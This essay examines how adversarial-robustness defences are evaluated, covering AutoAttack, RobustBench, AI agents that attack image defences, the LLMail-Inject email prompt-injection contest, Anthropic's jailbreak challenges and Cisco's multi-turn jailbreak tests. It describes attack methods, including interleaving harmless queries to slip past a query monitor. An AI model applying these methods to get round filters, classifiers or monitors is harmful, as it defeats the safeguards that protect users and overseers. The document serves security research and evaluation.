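Authors also have some control over how hard the test is. For one defence, three attacks left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, only the strongest attack, which left 0.71%, kept a perfect score. They advise authors to start with the hardest version, make it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then compare the attack with random guessing. An author who wants to pass could choose an easy version, so readers also need to see the random-guessing score. Authors would also have to adapt the test themselves for defences without a simple last layer.

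### Indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) present software that measures six signs that something is wrong with the attack itself, and they give a fix for each.

| Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among nearly identical images | Average the gradient over random changes (EOT) |
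| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the full defence with a suitable loss |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss |

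Pintor and colleagues found the third problem in the versions of projected gradient descent in the four most popular attack libraries. These versions returned the last image they generated, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. A team using a standard tool as instructed could therefore publish an inflated robustness figure without having a selfish motive or an unusual lack of skill.

They then repeated the original attacks on seven defences and applied the repairs that the indicators suggested. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images for each defence.

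| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because they already knew that the original evaluations were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators would have caught known mistakes, but are weaker evidence that they would catch unknown ones. Two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered none of the indicators. Angelo Sotgiu, first author of Deep Neural Rejection, was also on the team that broke it here.

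For k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still flagged a problem after the repairs, suggesting that a better attack could push accuracy below 9%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to almost nothing. The indicators also flagged the attacks on six models that nobody had broken, most of them from the RobustBench ranking. On some images, the attack failed even with no limit on how much it could change the image. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not go on to find a stronger attack, so the models' true robustness may be close to the measured figure.

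Even if no indicator is triggered, a stronger attack may still exist, just as a program that passes its tests may still contain bugs. The first four repairs are mostly mechanical, but the last two require a new loss designed for the particular defence, which the software can't supply. An author who finds one of the last two problems must still decide whether to spend weeks solving it.

### AutoAttack

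A standard attack takes most of these decisions away from the author. In the study described earlier, Croce and Hein tested each published model with AutoAttack, their package of four attacks. It counts an image as broken if any of the four breaks it.

- APGD-CE is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.
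- APGD-DLR is the same method with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that gives the image another label, also trying nine labels.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, so gradient masking can't mislead it.

APGD starts with steps twice as long as the cap ε and checks its progress at preset points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and searches more finely later.

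The second loss, called the difference of logits ratio, fixes another common weakness. Let z_y be the model's raw score for the correct label, and let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ be its three highest scores in order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Suppose the correct label scores 12 and the next two labels score 4 and 2. The loss is −(12 − 4) / (12 − 2) = −0.8. If the attack raises the second score to 10, the loss rises to −0.2, and it passes 0 when the label changes. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the model's answers nor this loss. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication would make the model so confident that the computed gradient could vanish. (AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula when it aims at a particular label.)

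Croce and Hein fixed every setting, including 100 steps for each run of a gradient attack and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. That makes 1,900 gradient-based steps per image. Two people who test the same model with the package should therefore get nearly the same result, even if one of them built the model.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 models without random components. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining model, the original paper's figure was 0.03 points lower, but its attack had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The drop was usually much smaller for adversarially trained models. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' original network, for example, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

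AutoAttack also gave lower robust accuracy for all nine models with random components, by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases. For these nine models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB.

AutoAttack took about as much computation on average as the original evaluations, so a lack of computing time can't explain why so many of them were weak. The original authors had used less effective attacks, perhaps because nobody had yet combined the four in AutoAttack, or because they had no reason to look for a better combination. After 2020, authors had much less excuse for not knowing how to set up a strong general attack.

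### RobustBench's rules

The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack to compare defended models. A fixed attack works well only on some kinds of defence, so Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions. A model must have a gradient that is generally not zero, always give the same output for the same image, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying the image. These conditions exclude many defences whose robustness AutoAttack could overestimate, including most that clean an image with random steps before classifying it.

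The ranking also accepts results from stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, meaning the lowest anyone has demonstrated. It also shows a warning when Square Attack does better than the three gradient-based attacks. This automates the reviewers' check that compares white-box and black-box results.

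In RobustBench's table from about the end of 2020, the second rule applied to five models. The authors' own attack had given a slightly lower figure than AutoAttack, so the ranking used the authors' figure. The largest difference was 0.06 percentage points. Some teams therefore attacked their own defence at least as hard as a good standard attack would have, even though this made their result look slightly worse.

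### When everyone knows the attack

If every paper has to report accuracy under AutoAttack, researchers will choose designs that do well against AutoAttack. This can inflate results even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and AutoAttack overestimates their accuracy by 0 to 5 points. If the team publishes the version with the best score, it will pick the one that AutoAttack overestimates most and report about 55%.

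Some defences withstand AutoAttack better than they withstand an attack designed for them. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack reduced the accuracy of a JPEG compression defence to 1%, while the stronger of AutoAttack's two APGD attacks left it at 51%. For random image transformations, the repaired attack left 0% and the stronger APGD attack 12%. RobustBench's conditions would exclude both of these defences, but they admitted k-Winners-Take-All. RobustBench listed an adversarially trained version at 18.50% accuracy, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced such a network to 0.16%. The two tests may have used different trained copies, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

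Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. It still rules out many bad results when used as a minimum. To stop new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues also ask outsiders for adaptive attacks, especially on entries flagged in the ranking as possible overestimates. But authors can easily stop at the minimum, because running AutoAttack satisfies a recognised standard and they still gain nothing by designing a stronger attack of their own.

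According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench contained 186 defended models in four categories by July 2026. The largest category, CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255, had 98 models with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust of these, MeanSparse, classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The record had risen by less than 10 points since the end of 2020, when the leading model had a robust accuracy of 65.87%.

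This slow progress is more believable than the sudden jumps claimed in earlier papers, though some of it may reflect adaptation to AutoAttack. None of the 98 models dates from after 2024. The ranking is still a useful reference for image classifiers, but it does not cover the language model defences in recent papers.

### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks avoid the problem of a known target, but someone has to design one for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that software could not fully automate this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of it a language model could do by itself.

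The researchers began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed distinct image defences and came with code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The final benchmark has 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers. To compare tidy code with real research code, they also included 24 simplified versions that Carlini and a colleague had written as exercises for students.

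The agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that stay within the permitted limit. Carlini, Rando and colleagues had it work in four stages:

1. Write a program that runs the defended model on an image and returns its scores.
2. Make the whole program differentiable, which may involve replacing a step that blocks the gradient.
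3. Try a single-step attack to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. A computer can check this without human judgement by running the model on the altered images and counting the errors.

In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real code used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Many failures had little to do with attacks. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version didn't have. Other failures support Tramèr and colleagues' view. When a gradient existed but didn't lead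 to an adversarial example, the agent never found the right repair.

Scores were higher in the conference version that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 87% and 37%. These models are now several generations old, so agents could probably break more by late 2026.

The scores don't directly measure how many claims were refuted. An agent could "break" cascade adversarial training, whose authors claimed only 16% robust accuracy, by confirming that figure. It would get no credit for reducing Mixup Inference's robust accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, although that removed most of the defence's claimed benefit. Carlini, Rando and colleagues also warn that some of the defences may run with poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the original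 defence. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving the agent the attack paper did not improve its results much.

Researchers have since automated attacks on language models as well. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new prompt injections instead of using AgentDojo's fixed ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed injections close to zero on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The generated injections got past all of them except Progent, which limits what the agent may do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a defence.

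Automated attacks can't yet replace human attackers. Nasr and colleagues want evaluations of language model defences to include people, because the contestants in their study succeeded where the automated search had failed.

### What cheap attacks change

Running the March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees. In the earlier model of attack effort, this lowers c, the author's cost for each unit of effort. It also raises q, the chance that somebody later breaks a weakly tested defence, because outsiders can run the same agents. Suppose that c falls to 0 and q rises to 1 for a weak test, with the other invented numbers as before. An author with a weak defence then faces these payoffs:

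- Weak test: 0.5 × (10 − 1 × 5) = 2.50
- Thorough test: 0.05 × (10 − 0.05 × 5) ≈ 0.49

The weak test still leaves the author better off, but by about 2.0 instead of 4.7. The author's loss from a public break, B, would have to rise from 5 to about 9 to make the thorough test the better choice, compared with about 37 under the original costs and risks. If the defence is sound, nobody breaks it later, and the chance of acceptance is 0.5 after either test. Both tests then yield 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the author no longer saves anything by stopping early.

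The author can still choose the agent, how long it runs and how many times it tries. As with random restarts, one run can easily miss a weakness that ten would probably find. An author who stops after one failed run can truthfully report that the defence survived an automated adaptive attack. Reviewers would need to know the agent, its budget and the number of runs, and any successful run would have to count as breaking the defence.

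A conference could take the choice away by running the agent itself. At the highest of those prices, testing 100 defence papers would cost $374 in model fees, plus computing time. Authors could still run the same agent beforehand and change their defence until the agent failed to break it, but an agent that designs a new attack each time is harder to prepare for than a fixed package. Getting the defences' code to run would probably be harder than paying for the attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code but could get the code to work for only 46, so a conference would first have to require code that runs.

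## Independent attackers and their own interests

If a conference runs the attacks itself, the authors no longer control how their defence is tested. Contests, bounties and rival research teams can have the same effect. But outside attackers usually gain from breaking a defence, which gives them a reason to try hard and also to overstate what they broke.

### What separating the roles requires

In the earlier model, the author chooses the attack effort e. Having someone else attack the defence helps only if that person has a reason to choose a higher e. A colleague who runs a few attacks as a favour has little reason to do so, but an attacker who can win money or publish a paper has a good reason.

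The attacker also needs to know how the defence works, or a failed attack may show only that the design was secret. They need enough access and time, since some attacks look hopeless until late in the search, as Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel did. The defence has to stay the same while they work, and Sabre did not. Somebody also has to publish the result whether the attack succeeds or fails, because readers get a distorted picture if companies publish only the contests they win and attackers publish only their successes.

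Three contests met these conditions to different degrees. The first took place at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in 2017. In the second, LLMail-Inject, people attacked an email assistant. In the third, a public challenge run by Anthropic, they tried to jailbreak its model Claude.

| | NIPS 2017 | LLMail-Inject | Anthropic's public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a break | Place in a ranking | Share of $10,000 | $10,000 or $20,000 for passing every level first |
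| Knowledge of the defence | Almost none | How it works, without the exact prompts | A paper that omits some details |
| Access | No queries | 461,640 tries, with feedback on each | Over 300,000 chats |
| Time | Three months | Eight weeks, then five | One week |

### The NIPS 2017 competition

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) say they held the contest partly because having separate teams attack and defend simulates real security much better than a test by the defence's proposer. Teams entered 107 defences and 156 attacks, all as finished programs. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, trimmed any change that exceeded the permitted limit so that nobody could win by violating the threat model, and tested every defence on the resulting images.

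| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy against its most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The ranking used each defence's average score across attacks, which hid the winner's weakness. The raw scores imply that 145 attacks counted, so an attack that fooled the winning defence on every image would have lowered its average by less than 0.7 percentage points. A real attacker would pick the most effective attack, and the defence in 24th place had the best score against its most effective attack, at 53.6%. Even that score is probably too high, since an attacker could combine several of the attacks.

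The scoring also gave attackers the wrong incentive. An attack earned a point for each defence it fooled on each image, so attackers could score well by fooling typical defences and had little reason to study the strongest one.

The attackers could not have studied any of the defences closely, since they never saw the other entries. The organisers' baseline was an exception because, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), its developers released the model after the first round, so anyone could attack it with full knowledge. That probably helps explain the baseline's 1.9%, although another defence, in fifth place, fell to 6.8%.

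Soon after the contest, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a new attack on rebuilt versions of the top defences and the baselines. The new attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the contest.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a simulated assistant that reads a user's email. A participant wrote an email with a hidden instruction and won if the assistant obeyed it by sending a particular message to a particular address. After each try, the participant learned whether the email had reached the model, evaded the defence and triggered the right action, but never saw the model's reply.

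Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the first phase succeeded. As in Nasr and colleagues' contest, though, the success rate per submission is a poor measure of how strong the defences were, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the teams that eventually beat each defence. The next table covers the level in which the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

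| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker (looks for a change of task in a model's internal activity) | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All of them together | 16.6% |

Across all levels, teams that beat the text classifier had failed 89 times on average, and teams that beat the judge had failed 506 times. A limit of 100 tries would probably have made the judge look much safer than it was.

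The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. This is better evidence than most authors have for their own defences, but Abdelnabi and colleagues changed so much at once that they can't say which change helped. The second phase was also shorter and drew only 218 new people, compared with 621 in the first. The full set would be hard to use in practice, since stacked defences wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 real business emails.

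Using outside attackers doesn't remove the organisers' interests. The text classifier is a Microsoft product, most of the core organisers worked at Microsoft, and five of them had helped to design TaskTracker. They still report that the text classifier was the weakest defence, and they released every submission, including the failures. They say that another contest's organisers have not released its 1.8 million submissions.

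### Anthropic's two tests

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trained to screen Claude's inputs and outputs. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, in which one method gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that before the public challenge, Anthropic invited 405 people to a private test and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions. According to The Decoder (2025), 183 people took part over two months. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype they attacked refused far more requests than later versions did, so the result doesn't apply to a system people would want to use.

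The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, reports 339 participants. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Its safety policy allows it to release more capable models if its safeguards are good enough, and in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post announcing the work, it hopes that these filters could meet that standard. The company also decided what counted as a break. One report in the private test looked like a universal jailbreak, but the system turned out to be sending up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues disclose this but attribute it to a fault in the surrounding software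 and don't count it against the classifiers. A real attacker could exploit a failure in either part.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal gaps. Anthropic's reason is that a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. That threat model is defensible, but "no universal jailbreak" is a much narrower result than "no jailbreak". Participants in the private test did extract some harmful information, and the best of them got answers to six of the ten questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

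### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize shows that the people who tried did not produce a break that met the rules with the access and time they had. How much more it shows depends on who they were and how hard they tried.

Suppose each attacker independently has the same chance p of succeeding. The chance that all 183 fail is (1 − p)¹⁸³, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1.6%. The private test is therefore compatible with a method that one attacker in 62 would find. At that rate, five or six of 339 attackers would find it. The two tests had different questions and prizes, but the private result was not a good reason to expect that nobody would win the public challenge.

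Attackers can also stop early, for much the same reason as authors. If one person had won the top prize of $15,000, it would have come to at most $5 for each hour that people spent on the private test. Someone who thinks another 100 hours would add a 2% chance of winning expects to earn $300, or $3 an hour. Many people take part for fun or reputation. Otherwise, LLMail-Inject would have had few entrants. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) offered $10,000, split among four teams, which is about $16 for each person who registered for the first phase. The winners could also present their work at a conference. Someone with a working jailbreak may still keep it secret if it is worth more to them than the prize.

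Organisers can make a failed contest more informative by reporting how much serious effort went into it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests newer versions of Anthropic's filters under similar rules, with eight questions and the same bar of half an unguarded model's score. It counts a participant's queries only if the filters refused more than 5% of them, because some people may have used the free access for other things. Otherwise, ordinary chat could make up most of the total.

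A claimed prize is easier to interpret than an unclaimed one because it shows that the defence can be beaten. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, for example, at least one participant beat each challenge.

### More attack papers than defence papers

Contest organisers set the rules before anyone attacks, but researchers who publish an attack outside a contest choose the target, threat model and definition of success themselves. This gives them the same kind of freedom as researchers who test their own defence. They can pick an easy target, exceed the limits the defence was designed for, or assume access no real attacker would have. Other people can check whether an adversarial example works, so any exaggeration is more likely to be about what the break means.

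*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards attacks too much. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 to 1 |
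| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 to 1 |
| All, including preprints and others | 644 | 518 | 1.24 to 1 |

AI venues overall had nearly equal numbers of attack and defence papers, but the ratio varied widely between venues. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML each had more defence papers than attack papers, while CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had 4.64 attack papers for every defence paper.

Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to a difference in standards. An attack can succeed on one version of one model in favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and datasets, withstand adaptive attackers and preserve ordinary accuracy. Attacks are also easier to demonstrate, and companies may keep their working defences private.

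The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which surveys are included. With duplicates included, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. A survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. A survey of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, and leaving out only that one raises the ratio to 1.92.

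The labels required judgement too. Zhang relied on each paper's title and the survey's description of it, checked the abstract when those were unclear, and labelled papers with both an attack and a defence by their main contribution. Tools that help people avoid facial recognition count as attacks, although their users would probably call them protection. Zhang acknowledges that citations in surveys show how the surveys represent a field and don't measure its total output. They also can't show how many defence papers reviewers rejected. The figures fit strict reviewing of defences, but they would look the same if researchers had submitted fewer of them.

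Many attack papers show that an undefended system fails, and re-evaluations of published defences were rare when Carlini and colleagues counted them in 2019. So even if attack papers outnumber defence papers, the field could have too many attack papers and still too few thorough, independent tests of published defences.

### Whether the stricter standard is fair

Reviewers ask for more evidence from defence papers than from attack papers partly because defence papers make a larger claim. A claim of robustness covers every permitted change to an input, while an attack paper needs to show only one change that defeats the defence.

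In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) reject this argument as a full justification. They say that reviewers now turn down defences merely because they suspect some attack would work. At ICLR 2020, a reviewer asked a defence's authors for an adaptive evaluation they had already done. The authors asked how to make it stronger and got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues count 21 attack papers and only 4 defence papers on this kind of attack at two security conferences in 2023.

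Past defences have been broken often enough that it is reasonable for a reviewer to suspect a new one was tested too weakly, but an honest team can't act on that suspicion unless the reviewer says what is missing. A narrower claim would help, because a defence meant to stop only attackers limited to 1,000 queries has to withstand fewer attacks than one meant to stop every attacker.

Attack papers can also make large claims. One example is enough to show that an input fools a model, but a laboratory result doesn't establish that the attack threatens hospitals, because that depends on what people in hospitals can do.

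### Access that real attackers lack

Eykholt and colleagues examine one such case, a 2023 paper on software that looks for improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who first opens other records to make the forbidden access look normal. The paper assumes that the attacker has the detection model, including its weights, and knows much of the hospital's access log.

The log for one week has about 82,500 entries, and an attacker with partial knowledge needs to know roughly 24,700 of them. A doctor sees about 20 patients a day, so would know about 140 entries from a seven-day week and have to work out the other 24,600 or so. Hospital staff would also have no ordinary reason to have the detection model. Somebody in the IT department might have it, but could probably bypass the model altogether.

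Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to consider the whole system. Many attacks send a series of nearly identical inputs, which a monitor can detect. When the researchers attacked an adversarially trained image classifier 100 times with each of two methods, one monitor caught projected gradient descent 93 times and the black-box Square Attack 87 times. When they mixed enough harmless images in between the attack queries, the attacker almost always succeeded, but this took more queries and a good guess at how many past inputs the monitor stored.

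Monitoring does nothing against an attacker who already has the model's weights, since they can run the attack on their own computer. Some attackers do have the weights, and anyone can download those of an open model. Eykholt and colleagues describe a badly configured server that exposed the code and passwords of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and an email security firm that put its model's scores in message headers, which let researchers build a copy. Assuming that an attacker has the weights can therefore be realistic in other settings, even if it is absurd for a hospital.

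An attack's realism matters less when re-evaluating a defence. If a paper claims robustness to an attacker with full access, an attack with full access refutes that claim, whether or not such an attacker exists. Realism matters more when someone uses the result to judge how much danger a deployed system is in.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, take up that decision. They argue that most companies don't need robust models, because attacks are unlikely or because other safeguards are cheaper. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every mistake costs the same and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having only if

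z < A·p

If a company's model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for a defence. But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation gives a limit of about 48 points. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad.

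### Commercial interests

Companies that sell protection gain from reports that models' safeguards fail, while the models' sellers gain from reports that the safeguards hold. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes an example from May 2026, in which Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker adapts to refusals.

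| Model | Attack success, single prompt | Attack success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | – | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Claude models | low single digits | 11–16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | higher than in conversation | about 8% |

Cisco's main point, that single prompts understate what a persistent attacker can do, agrees with the independent evidence on adaptive attacks. It also suits Cisco's commercial interests, because the company sells protection. Cisco advises organisations to publish success rates by type of attack, hold back a model if some of these rates get worse, and review by hand any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. More than half of the tested models would need that review. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, also told Help Net Security that guardrails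 reduce the risk without eliminating it, a statement that does little to promote the company's products.

The result for Nova 2 Lite deserves more suspicion than the high figures. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send a single prompt, so on the same requests the conversational attack should do at least as well. It did worse on all three of Amazon's Nova models. Either the two tests used different requests, or Cisco's conversational attack was weak against these models despite the company's interest in finding weaknesses. If the attack was weak, the 8% may be far below what a better attacker would achieve.

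### Fair rules for breaks

Attackers should work within the threat model stated in the defence paper, or say exactly where they departed from it. Contest organisers can enforce this automatically, as the NIPS organisers did by clipping the images to the allowed perturbation. If an attack paper also warns of real-world danger, it should explain what access the attacker needs and how someone could get it.

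Attackers should contact the defence's authors before publishing. The authors can spot a wrong setting or an outdated copy of the code, and the exchange may improve the defence. Eykholt and colleagues give the example of AI-Guardian, an image defence that improved after its authors worked with the people who had found its flaws. But the authors must not be able to block publication. Carlini waited weeks for code from Sabre's designers, so a fixed deadline makes sense.

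The attack code, the adversarial examples and the exact version of the defence should all be public. For language models, the replies counted as successes should also be public, unless they contain dangerous information, in which case an independent person can check them.

Failed attacks are the hardest results to publish. Suppose a team attacks 20 defences, breaks 8 and writes a paper about those 8. Every claim in the paper may be true, but readers will think the attack always works. The team could prevent this by listing its targets before it starts and reporting on all of them, with the time and computation used on each. Such a report would be stronger evidence for the 12 surviving defences than anything their own authors could write, because it would come from people who had wanted to break them.

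Independent attackers who earn only from breaking a defence will choose easy targets and drop the difficult ones. If they earn the same whatever happens, they have no more reason to try hard than a colleague who runs a few attacks as a favour. A sponsor could pay them for their time on an assigned defence, add a bonus for breaking it, and publish the result either way.
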